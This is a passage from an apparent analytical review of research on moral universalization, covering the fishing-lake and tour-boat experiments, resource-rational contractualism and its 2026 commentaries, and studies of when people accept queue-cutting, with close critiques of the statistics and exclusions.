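Here k is the number of adjusted parameters, and L is the probability of the data under the model with its best-fitting values. Lower scores are better, but only differences between scores for the same data are meaningful. The AIC was 609 with people's ratings and 621 with the flat-sided curve. Both versions adjust only τ and β, so their penalties are equal and the difference of 12 comes entirely from the fit. The observed judgments are therefore e^(12/2) ≈ 400 times as probable with the ratings as with the flat-sided curve.

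People's own ratings of harm clearly help the formula predict their answers, but the large overall difference builds up over many judgments, and the ratings add little to the prediction of any one answer. If each of the 95 people contributed six yes-or-no answers, the formula assigned a typical probability of about 0.59 to the answer a person chose with the ratings and 0.58 without them, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

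The ratings also came from different people than the judgments did. A stronger test would ask the same people for both and see whether those who expect trouble when fewer people are interested also begin to object when fewer are interested. The comparison also doesn't test universalization against the rival models, because both scores belong to versions of universalization. Levine and colleagues don't report AIC scores for the rule-based and norm-based models, which they point out could not benefit from the ratings because neither uses a welfare curve.

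The paper gives the flat-sided curve a value of 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, which would make a ruined lake better than a healthy one. These values probably code harm, and this coding doesn't change the fit as long as τ can be negative.

### The people left out

Control questions excluded 39% of participants from the first fishing experiment, 42% from the second and 50% from the third, but only 6% of the people who rated how well things would go. Those raters only had to imagine a given number of users, whereas the people judging John had to accept that nobody would join him, however many wanted to. The difference suggests that many people find this hard to believe, although some of the excluded participants were surely careless.

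Excluding these participants makes sense because someone who thinks the neighbours will use the hook anyway is judging a different story, and we can't tell from their answer whether they are universalizing or are concerned with actual outcomes. Levine and colleagues also preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose exclusions to suit the results.

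But excluding people after they have read a story can undo the benefit of assigning the versions at random. Readers may find it easier to believe that nobody will use the hook when nobody wants it than when all nineteen neighbours do. If so, those who pass the questions in the high-interest version will be more trusting, on average, than those who pass in the low-interest version, and this could explain part of the difference in their judgments.

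Excluding people who failed the control questions is very unlikely to have created the effect in either experiment. If the two versions of the first experiment had equal numbers of participants and lost equal numbers, the story could have had no effect on the whole group of 1,000 only if the excluded people showed the opposite pattern to everyone else. They would have had to accept John's act about 50 points more often when everybody was interested than when nobody was. In the second experiment, the reversal would have to be about 58 points. It is hard to think why people who failed the control questions would respond like that.

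Excluding these people could easily have exaggerated the effects, however. Among the people who accepted the story's premises, the effect was 32 points in the first experiment and 42 in the second. If the excluded people's judgments did not depend on the version at all, the effect among everyone recruited would be about 19 points in the first experiment and about 24 in the second.

The third experiment lost the most people to exclusion, but its comparison between levels of interest is better protected because each participant judged all six. The same people judged John with no interested neighbours and with nineteen, so exclusion can't create a difference between those judgments. It could still affect the comparison between the two lakes, because different people read about each one. The statistical evidence is also weakest for that comparison.

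### Stating the threshold outright

Participants read how much fishing the lake could take and how many people wanted the hook, and they could naturally have assumed that the experimenters mentioned both numbers for a reason. The risk that this assumption affected their answers is greatest in the third experiment, where people read the same story six times with a single number changed. In the first two, each person judged only one version. Even if the changing number did put pressure on people in the third experiment to change their answers, most gave the same answer every time.

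The replications do not remove this problem, because they all state the numbers too. They also come from the original team. Le Pargneux describes research on agreement-based moral judgment in general as still in its infancy.

The experiments show how some people use these numbers once they have them, but not whether anyone would look for the numbers unprompted or what people do when nobody knows them. Levine told MIT News that a lack of information about the potential harm may be one reason people don't seem to universalize about problems such as climate change. Researchers could test this with the scenario of John's lake by telling some participants where the threshold lies, telling others only that overfishing is possible, and letting a third group find out only if they ask.

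## Whose losses count and what people might be approximating

If all twenty vacationers used the new hook, John would lose his extra catch, total welfare would fall, and each of his neighbours would have a reason to complain. People who ask "What if everybody did that?" could be objecting to any of these. We can't tell which from the fishing experiments, because all three happen together on John's lake.

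### Three reasons to call the imagined world bad

On a common Kantian reading, John's plan is wrong because it would defeat itself. Rule utilitarians add up everyone's welfare and object because U(20) is lower than U(0), whether the loss falls on John or on somebody else.

Contractualists ask whether the people affected could agree to let everyone use the hook. Le Pargneux describes several versions of this view. Rawls imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society, so that nobody could favour himself. Gauthier imagined self-interested people bargaining for mutual advantage. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he counted unfairness and lost freedom, as well as lost welfare, as possible grounds for rejecting a principle.

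Adding up welfare and looking for agreement often lead to the same verdict. If the total falls, at least one person must be worse off, and that person has a reason to refuse. The two standards can disagree when the total rises but someone loses. Suppose a noisy new motor would make nineteen fishermen better off by 2 units each but leave the owner of a lakeside guesthouse worse off by 10. Total welfare would rise by 28, but the owner would have no reason to agree unless the fishermen shared some of their gain.

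Anyone using a universalization test also has to specify how the principle applies to everyone. The philosopher Scott Forschler distinguishes two kinds of test. In a universal practice test, we imagine one world in which everybody follows the principle together. In a universal applicability test, we take each person and situation the principle could cover, one at a time, and judge whether following it there would be acceptable. Salomon's example of a rule against all violence passes a practice test but fails an applicability test when applied to someone facing a murderer. Ewing's taxpayer reasons that one person's share makes almost no difference, and that reasoning passes an applicability test but fails a practice test.

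People seem to judge John more by a practice test than by an applicability test. Anyone who knows that nobody else will use the hook can use it harmlessly, so an applicability test that took this knowledge into account would let John fish. But people seem to imagine everyone having the freedom to act, which not everyone would use.

### The tour boat

Levine and colleagues separated John's interests from his neighbours' by changing his job. He now runs a motorized tour boat, and a new motor oil would increase both his profits and the fishermen's. If too many people use the oil, it will destroy the fish population. Because John sells boat trips, his welfare is still higher with twenty users than with none, while the fishermen's is lower.

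Someone who cares only about John's welfare, or about whether his plan would defeat itself, should let him use the oil no matter how many fishermen want it. But someone who cares about everyone on the lake should become less accepting as more fishermen want it, as in the original story.

The researchers recruited 840 people to judge one of the two stories, with either high or low interest among the fishermen, and excluded 284 for failing control questions. In the tour-boat story, 71% accepted John's act when the fishermen were not interested in the oil, and 42% accepted it when they were. Acceptance also fell in the fishing story, and the two drops did not differ significantly (p = 0.59).

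Another 402 people, 16 of whom the researchers excluded, rated what would happen if only John used the new product and what would happen if everyone did. The table gives the percentage who thought that the fishermen or John would be no worse off, or that John would be no less likely to achieve his goal.

| | Fishing: only John | Fishing: everyone | Tour boat: only John | Tour boat: everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
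| Fishermen no worse off | 80% | 30% | 87% | 14% |
| John no worse off | 94% | 48% | 96% | 88% |
| John's goal no less likely | 97% | 62% | 96% | 90% |

In the tour-boat story, the figure for John's welfare is only 8 points lower when everyone uses the oil, and the figure for his goal is 6 points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant or large enough to explain a 29-point fall in acceptance. Levine and colleagues put the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that fall at 21.6 points. Their standard errors imply a lower end of about 19, but even that is well above 13 points, the upper end of their interval for the difference in John's welfare.

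Even the fishing story gives limited support to the idea that people look for self-defeating plans. Most raters (62%) thought John would be no less likely to achieve his goal if everyone used the hook, perhaps because he could catch plenty of fish before they ran out.

The tour-boat result is good evidence that people count other people's losses, but it doesn't show that nobody cares about John's own prospects. With a sample this size, the researchers could have missed a difference of about 15 points between the drops in the two stories. They also excluded a third of the people who judged John, and the paper lists preregistrations for the other fishing experiments with adults but not for this one.

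Kantians can also reply that a test for self-defeat is only one reading of Kant. Parfit's version, as Le Pargneux explains, requires principles that everyone could rationally will to be universal laws. The fishermen could hardly will a law that would ruin them, so John's use of the oil is wrong under this version as well.

### A sum or a bargain

In the tour-boat story, John gains and nineteen fishermen lose. Letting everyone use the oil would lower total welfare, and the fishermen would not agree to it. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that people might be adding up welfare or working out something more like a fair bargain, and that their data can't distinguish between these. We can't even tell whether people count John's profit, because one gain against nineteen losses would make little difference.

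The mathematician Nash showed in 1950 how a bargain can differ from a sum. Suppose two people will receive d₁ and d₂ if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome, worth u₁ and u₂ to them, that makes the product of their gains as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

*Resource rational contractualism* illustrates this with two people dividing ten tokens. Each token is worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Giving every token to the second person produces the largest sum, $20, but the first person gains nothing and has no reason to accept. If the second person receives t tokens, the product of their gains is (10 − t) × 2t, which is largest when t is 5. The first person then gains $5 and the second gains $10, so both benefit even though the sum is only $15.

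The solution also depends on what happens if the talks fail. In the tour boat case, if nobody may use the oil without an agreement, the fishermen can refuse to let everyone use it. If everyone may use it until they agree otherwise, John does well without a deal and the fishermen badly need one, so he could demand payment for giving up the oil. Most participants in the high-interest version thought he should not use it, which suggests that they weren't working out what he could get by bargaining hard from that position.

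An experimenter could test whether people are approximating a sum or a bargain with a case like the noisy motor, in which the total rises but one person loses. Kwon and colleagues later compared several such standards using judgments about queues.

### Universalization as a stand-in for negotiation

Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman favour the bargain. Their theory, *Resource rational contractualism*, appeared online in October 2024, and *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* proposes it as a guide for AI systems. The theory starts from the idea that morality helps people with conflicting interests find arrangements that benefit all of them. Ideally they would all negotiate, but this usually takes too much time and effort, so they use mental shortcuts that approximate what a negotiation would have produced. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited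 time, information and brainpower.

The paper calls this a triple theory, after Parfit's, because it connects three kinds of moral thinking that psychologists often treat as rivals. People care about agreement, but they can approximate one by weighing outcomes or following rules. A family might agree once that all the children's wishes count equally, then divide each cake by working out what would please the children, without negotiating again.

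Virtual bargaining is the shortcut closest to a real negotiation. People imagine what those affected by a particular act would agree to if they could discuss it. Someone might use it to decide whether to take a granola bar from a colleague's desk, and it can explain why a doctor may operate on an unconscious patient who would presumably consent. *Resource rational contractualism* describes an experiment in which participants judged a person who could earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour was out of reach. A model of virtual bargaining, which treats the act as acceptable if the neighbour's share of the money is large enough that they would have agreed, predicted participants' judgments better than models based on rules or welfare.

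Virtual bargaining also differs from standard game theory, where the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Nobody using the hook is not an equilibrium, because John could catch more fish by using it. People who think about what they would all agree to can still decide not to use it.

According to the theory, universalization uses the same kind of imagination to find a rule for everyone instead of a deal about one act. The two methods could give different answers about John. His neighbours lose nothing if he alone uses the hook, and they might agree to it in return for some of his extra fish, but they would not agree to a rule that lets everybody use it. Researchers could test which method people use by having John offer to share his catch. Virtual bargaining predicts that more people would then accept his act. The universalization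 formula predicts no change, because sharing wouldn't alter what happens to the lake if everyone uses the hook.

The table compares these methods with actual negotiation and with rules that people remember from earlier cases.

| Method | What it could look like on John's lake | When people should use it |
|---|---|---|
| Actual negotiation | The vacationers meet and agree on who may use the hook | The stakes are high or the case is unusual, and people can meet |
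| Virtual bargaining | John considers whether his neighbours would let him use it in return for some fish | A particular case needs an answer, but asking everyone is impractical |
| Universalization | John considers what would happen if everyone felt free to use it | Many people face the same choice and no suitable rule exists |
| Remembered rule | John recalls that people on this lake don't use the hook | Similar cases come up often and mistakes cost little |

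Universalization saves effort partly by comparing only two possible worlds. Negotiators could find an arrangement better than either. On the original lake, two people can use the hook without harm, so over a ten-week summer the twenty vacationers could take turns in pairs, each having it for a week. A rule against the hook protects the fish but also prevents this harmless use.

People do actually negotiate such rules. *Resource rational contractualism* cites field studies of fisheries and other commons, which found that rules generally work best when the people affected make and enforce them. Once a community has a good rule, its members can follow it without repeating the negotiation and teach it to newcomers.

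A simple formula shows how the stakes could affect the choice of method. If a method takes effort k and has probability e of producing a bad decision, and that decision causes a loss s, the expected total of effort and loss is k + s × e. Suppose a remembered rule takes 1 unit of effort and goes wrong 10% of the time, universalizing takes 5 units and goes wrong 4% of the time, and negotiating takes 50 units and goes wrong 1% of the time. If a bad decision causes a loss of 20 units, the rule has the lowest total, at 3. If the loss is 500, universalizing has the lowest total, at 25, compared with 51 for the rule and 55 for negotiating. If the loss is 5,000, negotiating has the lowest total, at 100.

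The theory also predicts that people will think harder about unusual situations, because old rules may not fit them, and that people will question a rule when they think they would gain from a new negotiation. Both predictions apply to John, since the hook is new and he is the one who wants it.

Wu, Ren and colleagues, in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, suggest that people may follow general rules when little is at stake and think harder when more is. *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment* examines the effect of the stakes in a case that people can judge either by virtual bargaining or by a standard rule. Life-and-death dilemmas don't fit this prediction well, because many people hold to a simple rule against killing even when breaking it would save more lives. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that mental capacity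 alone does not determine which method people use, partly because remembered judgments are so persistent. Defenders of the theory could answer that a firm rule against killing prevents even worse mistakes. But unless researchers measure effort and error separately from people's choices, the theory could explain almost any choice of method after the fact.

### Objections from the 2026 commentaries

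In June 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory and a response by Levine and her co-authors, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. They used the commentaries to revise the theory, and grouped their replies under possible extensions, challenges and wider applications. Their original article had already taken a position on several of the objections.

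*What is Morality for?*, by Lieder, Cheung and Maier, argues that aims other than agreement may also be able to unify the different kinds of moral thinking. One alternative is global consequentialism, which judges everything by its consequences, including rules, motives and ways of making decisions. On this view, universalization would be a way to find rules that increase total welfare with little computation. This is a serious problem for the contractualist account of universalization, because the fishing and tour-boat results fit both aims equally well.

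The original article's case for agreement relies mainly on other moral judgments. If people were simply maximizing welfare, they should expect a rich baker to give a poor customer bread for free, but they generally think the customer should pay something. People also think a promise binds until both sides release each other, even if breaking it would do slightly more good. These examples favour agreement over a simple sum of welfare. They are weaker evidence against global consequentialism, which can endorse markets and promises because these practices do good overall.

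Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory has trouble with more of our moral judgments than the original article acknowledges, including those about animals and people not yet born, and that rival theories have trouble with fewer. Neither animals nor future people can negotiate. The original article leaves open how people decide who is part of a bargain, but it suggests that they may extend habits of fair treatment to those without bargaining power, or imagine an agreement made without knowing who they will be, as in Rawls's theory. The fishing experiments don't test any of this, because the vacationers who want the hook would also lose the fish. A version in which the lake collapsed only after they had all left for good, leaving nothing for future visitors, would show whether people count losses to those who had no say.

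Another objection is that the theory misses what morality feels like. Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, say that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, and don't feel free to change, invent or ignore them as they would the terms of a deal. A town can vote to change its parking rules, but few people think a vote could make slavery right. The hook case seems more like parking. If the vacationers agreed to restock the lake every autumn and let everyone use the hook, there would be little reason to object to John using it. The objection therefore weakens the theory as a general account of morality more than it weakens its account of universalization. A contractualist can also accept that obligations feel external. Le Pargneux describes an evolutionary theory by André and colleagues in which natural selection gave people a sense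 of duty because it made them better cooperative partners.

Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that the theory conflates two ideas of agreement. Contractarians such as Gauthier base morality on deals between self-interested people, while contractualists in the narrower sense, such as Scanlon, base it on what people can justify to one another as equals. The original article acknowledges that it uses "contractualism" for both. It also concedes that bargaining theory gives no reason to object when a desperate worker accepts terrible pay, although many people do object. It suggests that bargaining over general rules could explain some of our preference for equality, because people who will sometimes be strong and sometimes weak have reason to want rules that protect the weak. But John can expect to gain from the oil every time, so this doesn't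 explain why he should give it up. Explaining that requires either a standard of fairness between equals or some uncertainty about who will own the tour boat.

The fairness of a procedure also affects people's judgments, but the universalization formula doesn't account for it. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point to evidence that people often accept outcomes they would otherwise reject if they think the procedure was fair. People might disapprove of John less if the vacationers had drawn lots for the hook and he had won.

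*Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process*, another of the commentaries, accepts the theory's aim but rejects its account of how people reach moral judgments. Evolution could have given people intuitions that favour mutual benefit without their imagining a negotiation. The universalization experiments don't show otherwise, since the formula that fits their results doesn't include bargaining. The disagreement is hard to settle by asking people how they reached a judgment because, as Le Pargneux notes, virtual bargaining often involves no conscious or verbal reasoning.

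People's mistakes may be more informative. Mullen and Bauman report that negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, and that people often misunderstand the other side even after negotiating. If people judge by simulating negotiations, they should make similar mistakes in moral judgment. For example, someone asked to imagine being John should be too confident that the neighbours would let him use the hook, and that confidence should predict whether he thinks using it is acceptable.

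## When people accept cutting in line

No rule covered John's new hook, so the people judging him had to decide whether there should be one. In contrast, people already know the rule against cutting in line and can think of exceptions to it. For example, a deli customer who drops a spoon can usually go straight to the counter for another. If people universalize to judge new acts, they may also do so to decide whether to excuse someone for breaking an old rule.

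### Spoons, sandwiches and departing flights

For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Edmond Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person imagined standing in a line at a deli, outside a bathroom or at airport security, then read six to twelve short cases in which somebody wanted to go to the front and said whether each was OK. The 25 cases differed in how long the cutter would delay the line, how much the cutter would gain, whether the people waiting would gain anything, and how often the situation comes up.

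| Line | Reason for going to the front | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | A customer dropped his spoon | 85% |
| Deli | A customer wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli | A customer wants to buy another soda | 31% |
| Deli | A customer wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | Someone is about to throw up | 86% |
| Bathroom | Someone only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
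| Bathroom | Someone needs to use the bathroom | 25% |
| Airport | The flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | The flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

These percentages come from the paper's appendix, where they aren't labeled as acceptances or rejections, but only one reading fits the order of the cases in the paper's chart. The percentages also imply about 400 respondents, so they seem to include most of the people who failed the attention check.

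Neither of two simple rules fits these judgments. If people followed a flat rule against cutting, few would accept it in any of these cases. A slightly better rule would let people cut if they don't want what the line is for, which would allow cutting for a spoon but not for a sandwich. But this rule fails for the diabetic, who wants to buy food like everyone else in line, and for the customer with a series of questions about next week's catering order, who isn't buying lunch but whom only 31% would let through.

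Universalization can explain some of this pattern. Few people drop their spoons, so a deli could let all of them go to the front without much trouble. But everyone in the line wants to order food, and if they all felt free to do so at the front, there would be no line. Awad and colleagues asked participants to rate how much better or worse off the deli's customers would be if everyone "in this situation" cut. They also asked how the cutter, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line would fare, and how likely the situation was.

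Of all these ratings, the one for universalization correlated most strongly with people's moral judgments. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same people gave both the ratings and the judgments. Someone who dislikes a particular cutter may rate every consequence as bad, including the imagined ones. The ratings of how different people in the line would fare were also closely related to one another, and the researchers did not report how much worse their predictions became without universalization.

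The 2024 journal version of *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* does test predictions, but only with all the information combined. A model that used the location, the cutter's reason and a person's own ratings predicted that person's yes-or-no answer correctly 78.7% of the time, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. Judging by the appendix, guessing the more common answer for each case would be right about 72% of the time. So the ratings, including universalization, add only about seven percentage points to the accuracy possible from the case alone. The ratings could still explain why most people accept cutting for a spoon but not for a sandwich, but this test doesn't measure that.

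Half the participants rated the consequences before making their moral judgments, and half did so afterwards. The order made no statistically significant difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the consequences without being asked. But the order would also make no difference if people never used these ratings to reach their judgments. The groups were also so small that even the gap on the catering questions, where acceptance was 24% among people who judged first and 38% among those who rated first, was not significant.

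### Letting someone go first

There is another possible reason why a good excuse matters. We stand in lines all our lives, so we might let a stranger with an urgent need go first because we would want the same favour another day. White, Bhui and colleagues (2024), in *Moral flexibility in applying queuing norms can be explained by contractualist principles*, took this idea from a game-theoretic model by Allon and Hanany. In that model, self-interested people can sustain a practice of letting urgent cases through if

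δ/(1 − δ) ≥ [c_L/(c_H − c_L)] × 1/[α(1 − α)]

Here δ is how much people value future turns in line compared with the present one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally). The cost of waiting is c_H for someone in a hurry and c_L for everyone else, and α is the share of people who are in a hurry. Suppose c_H is five times c_L. If half of people are in a hurry, the practice can survive as long as δ is at least 0.5. If only 5% are, δ must be at least 0.84, because the people who give way will rarely need the favour themselves. The threshold is also 0.84 if 95% are in a hurry, because then nearly everyone is asking for the favour.

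White and colleagues tested the idea with cartoons of children lining up for a snack. In two studies, with 48 and 200 adults after exclusions, people judged whether a child could go to the front. They, or others in the same sample, also rated how bad waiting would be for that child and how often the situation arose. The model combined the condition above with a simpler principle, that whoever does the waiting should get the reward. For example, one child had waited a full turn but received a bag in which half the cookies were crushed, so by this principle he was still owed something. The model's predictions correlated above 0.9 with average judgments, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the researchers tested the model on the same cases they had fitted it to, so it might do less well on new ones.

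White and colleagues think this involves both universalization and virtual bargaining, but the two can lead to different judgments about rare excuses. Someone who universalizes has little reason to object to an excuse that hardly anyone will use. In the repeated game, a very rare excuse is harder to support because people in the line can't expect to use it themselves. Researchers could compare the two explanations by describing the same emergency as either rare or fairly common. If people universalize, they should be more willing to accept the excuse when the emergency is described as rare.

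The repeated game also requires some people to be in more of a hurry than others. If everyone has the same waiting cost, c_H − c_L is zero, and nobody gains in the long run by giving way. Any cutting that people accept in such a line must have a different explanation.

### A line for water

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2022) created lines of this kind in a video game for *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*. Eight characters start in a line near a source of water. Each has to fill one bucket and carry it to a storage area, and earns more points for doing so faster. No character has a special reason to cut, such as a dropped spoon or a flight to catch, so whether cutting is acceptable depends on the layout. Characters have to take turns at a single well, but along a wide stream they can all fill their buckets at once, and standing in line just slows them down.

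In the first experiment, 58 participants watched videos in which one, some or all of the characters left the line. When only one left, participants accepted it in 28% of trials on maps that needed a line and 89% on maps that didn't, as we would expect if they were universalizing. But on the maps that needed a line, acceptance rose to 57% when three or four characters left and 72% when all eight did. The imagined world in which everyone feels free to leave is the same in all three cases, so universalization can't explain the rise. Participants may care less about a norm once others have abandoned it, or they may see little point in waiting once the line has broken up.

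In the second experiment, the other seven characters had to lock in their choices before each scene began, so one cutter could not attract followers, a possibility that also complicated the fishing experiments. People still accepted cutting in only 20% of trials at a single well, compared with 72% at a long stream. The group took equally long to get its water in every video, so the total delay can't explain the difference either. But it may have mattered who had to wait, because a cutter at the well takes a place that somebody else was about to have, and a person could object to that without universalizing.

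### Simulating everyone leaving the line

In 2023, Kwon and colleagues expanded the game to measure the actual and imagined consequences separately. They made 39 videos, which they called maps, with different arrangements of wells, streams, rocks and trees. In each one, a single character leaves the line and heads straight for water. They recruited 49 people to rate how morally acceptable this was, from −50 to 50, and another 50 to rate how much better or worse off everyone would be if everyone felt free to leave the line. After exclusions, 39 people remained in the first group and 43 in the second.

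This design improves on the fishing stories in two ways. Nobody told the participants how many cutters it would take to cause trouble, so they had to work it out from the map. The people making moral judgments never saw the question about everyone leaving, so it couldn't have prompted them to universalize.

To find out what would really happen if everyone left, Kwon and colleagues used a planner, a program that works out the shortest route to a goal. Every character wants water as fast as possible, so all eight count as interested parties. At each time step, each character plans the shortest route to the water, or back to storage once its bucket is full. It treats the other characters as obstacles that will stay where they are, moves one square, and then plans again. The probability that it makes a particular move a is

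P(a) = exp(−C(a)/T) / Σ exp(−C(a′)/T)

where C(a) is the length of the shortest route beginning with that move, and the sum covers all available moves a′. A higher T makes the characters more random. With T at 1, a character choosing between routes of ten and eleven steps takes the shorter one 73% of the time. The researchers set T at 0.0001, so a character practically always takes the shortest route, and chance only decides between routes of equal length. They kept this small amount of randomness because completely predictable characters sometimes blocked each other permanently.

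Two characters can't occupy the same square, so they move in the order they first stood in line. In a narrow passage they may follow the line anyway, because there is nowhere else to go. Kwon and colleagues ran the simulation five times for each map and averaged the results.

They then compared the simulated world with one in which everyone stays in line. They measured welfare mainly by the total time saved, divided by the time the last character would take if everyone stayed in line. The division stops large, slow maps from dominating the results.

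Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight characters take a total of 400 steps if they all queue, and the last one finishes after 80. One character cuts and saves 20 steps, while the five it passes lose 2 steps each. The total falls by 10, so in the actual outcome welfare rises by 10/80, or 0.125. In the universalized outcome, everyone leaves the line. If the resulting jam raises the total to 560 steps, welfare falls by 160/80, or 2.

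The actual outcome can also be bad in ways that total welfare doesn't capture. Kwon and colleagues measured the time lost by everyone who finished later than they would have in line, which is 10/80 in this example, and the number of places people lost, which is five. The count of places covers only characters using the same source, so a character who leaves for a different well makes nobody lose a place. The fourth measure was inequality, the time between the first and last characters finishing.

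### Three maps

On Map 36, all the characters can head straight for the water without colliding. Leaving the line makes things better whether one character does it or everyone does, and people rated it highly acceptable.

Another map has a single well at the end of a narrow path. Characters go in two at a time, fill their buckets together and come back out. One character leaves the line, goes to the front and follows two others into the path. This raises total welfare, reduces inequality and barely delays the others. But if everyone headed straight for the well, they would get in each other's way and all do badly. People judged that it was wrong to cut.

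Kwon and colleagues say that universalization largely explains this judgment. It may, but the cutter also went ahead of people who had been waiting. The paper's chart for this map shows the time they lost but not the places, so we can't tell from it how much losing their places mattered. On Map 20, too, one cutter improves some outcomes and universal cutting causes many collisions, but people's judgments were only neutral.

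Map 12 has the opposite pattern. If everyone left the line there, they would collide sometimes but have enough room to sort it out. But the one character who does leave slows many of the others down, and people judged this harshly. Someone who judged only by universalizing would have been more lenient.

### What universalization added

The simulation's results correlated at 0.84 with people's estimates of what would happen if everyone felt free to leave. People can therefore predict the consequences of universal cutting fairly well, at least on small maps they can see all at once.

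On its own, the simulated result of everyone leaving correlated with moral judgments at 0.65. The actual change in total welfare had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.73. The researchers then predicted the average judgment for each map from five measures together, and removed the measures one at a time to see what each contributed. The table also gives the AIC, the score used in the fishing study, which penalizes extra predictors and is better when lower.

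| Predictors of moral judgment | Correlation | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.89 | 314.3 |
| Without universalization | 0.84 | 326.2 |
| Without total welfare | 0.85 | 322.7 |
| Without places lost | 0.83 | 328.1 |
| Without time lost | 0.88 | 316.5 |
| Without inequality | 0.87 | 318.0 |

Including universalization raises the share of variation the model accounts for from about 70% to 79%. Only the loss of places adds more to that share. In the full model, going from the worst universalized outcomes to the best raises acceptability by roughly 30 points on the 100-point scale, all else equal.

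None of the participants rejected every case of cutting, so none were simply applying a "no cutting" rule everywhere, though the researchers counted a neutral rating of 0 as acceptance. The researchers also told participants that characters could either leave the line or wait in it. This makes cutting sound like a legitimate choice in the game and may have made participants more tolerant of it. At a real bus stop, a few people might reject all cutting.

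These results are averages. Universalization also helped predict the individual judgments of 64% of participants.

### How far the analysis can be trusted

A model with five predictors can fit results from only 39 maps partly by luck, and the ordinary AIC penalizes complicated models too little when there are so few data points. Applying the standard correction to the published scores reduces universalization's advantage from 11.9 to 10.9, which is still large. But some maps begin with the same scene and differ only in what the cutter does. These maps share the same universalized outcome, so there are fewer than 39 independent tests of universalization.

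The evidence for some of the other predictors is much weaker. Kwon and colleagues write that all five are significant in the full model, but they don't mark time lost as significant in their table. Its coefficient is 32.7 with a standard error of 16.8, just short of the usual significance threshold. Including it improves the small-sample-corrected AIC by only about 1.3.

The coefficient for time lost is also positive, which would mean that people approve more of cutting when others lose more time. When the researchers leave total welfare out of the model, the coefficient becomes negative, as one would expect. The sign changes because time lost is already part of the change in total welfare, which is the time some characters gain minus the time others lose. If total welfare is held fixed, more time lost by some means more time gained by others, so it is hard to tell which of the two people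 are responding to. The coefficient for inequality is positive as well, although few people would approve of cutting because it widens the gap between first and last. These coefficients shouldn't be read as a list of what people value.

Choosing a standard for universalization's imagined world raises a similar problem. Kwon and colleagues tried replacing total welfare in that world with the total time lost by those who would be worse off. The AIC was 314.3 with welfare and 315.8 with time lost, which makes the judgments only about twice as probable with welfare. The two standards are hard to separate because nearly everybody loses in a jam. Using the imagined world's inequality instead gave 325.0, barely better than leaving universalization out. Kwon and colleagues call that version significant too in the text, but again not in the table.

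So the study can't show whether people add up welfare or look for something everyone could agree to. Total time lost is a poor measure of whether everyone could agree, because a large loss to one person counts the same as several small losses with the same total. A better test, like the noisy motor case, would include maps where, if everyone cut, most characters would get their water sooner but one would be stuck at the back.

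The planner may also overestimate how badly things would go. Its characters don't anticipate one another's movements, whereas real people can step aside or let someone pass. It sends everyone straight to the water, even where this will obviously cause a jam. Real people who felt free to leave the line wouldn't necessarily do so, and might wait if they saw that the path was narrow.

People's estimates of what would happen if everyone cut depended partly on how well cutting went for the one person they had watched do it. The planner's figures don't have this bias, so the bias can't have created universalization's contribution to the full model. But if a cutter's success makes people think that universal cutting would go well, some of the apparent effect of actual outcomes may come from people universalizing but misjudging the result.

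The third of the 2022 experiments partly avoids this problem because its videos stopped shortly after the cutter left the line, before viewers could see the outcome. Across 13 maps, one group's estimates of what would happen if everyone cut correlated at 0.84 with another group's moral judgments. That analysis did not control for what viewers expected the lone cutter to cause, and they may well have expected one cutter to cause more trouble on the same maps where they expected eight to do so. Stopping the 2023 videos at the same point and asking viewers how they thought the lone cutter would affect the line would help separate the expected effects of one person cutting from those of everyone cutting.

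## How common the reasoning is among adults, children and countries

Estimates of how many adults universalize range from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds. They differ mainly because researchers have counted different things.

| Evidence | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between low and high interest in the hook | 76% − 44% = 32 points | Net share whose verdict would depend on the neighbours' interest |
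| Gap between a lake without a limit and one with a limit | 93% − 51% = 42 points | Net share whose verdict would depend on the limit |
| Six judgments of John by the same person | 27% | People who changed their answer at least once |
| Ratings of 39 queue videos by the same person | 64% | People whose ratings the universalized outcome helped predict |

### What the adult figures count

Levine and colleagues use the gaps between groups in their first two fishing experiments to estimate roughly what share of people universalize. For the second experiment, they put the share at about 35% rather than 42%.

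Each person in those experiments read only one version of the story, so we can't tell how anyone would have judged the other version. In the first experiment, the acceptance rates of the two groups differed by 32 percentage points, so at least 32% of people would accept John's act only when nobody else is interested. That share could be as high as 56% if another 24% would accept it only when everybody is interested. In the second experiment, the share who would accept the hook only on the lake without a limit must be between 42% and 49%. The lower ends of these ranges are more plausible, because it is hard to see why many people would object to the hook only when it is less of a threat.

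Even an exact value of u would exclude people who universalize but reach the same verdict in both versions. For example, someone might object to John either way because they expect the uninterested neighbours to want the hook once everyone felt free to use it.

The third fishing experiment comes closest to counting how many people reason this way, because each participant judged John's act at six levels of interest, meaning six different numbers of interested people. 55% always accepted the act, 18% always rejected it and 27% gave mixed answers. In the mixed group, acceptance fell mostly around the point where the number of interested people passed the lake's harm threshold.

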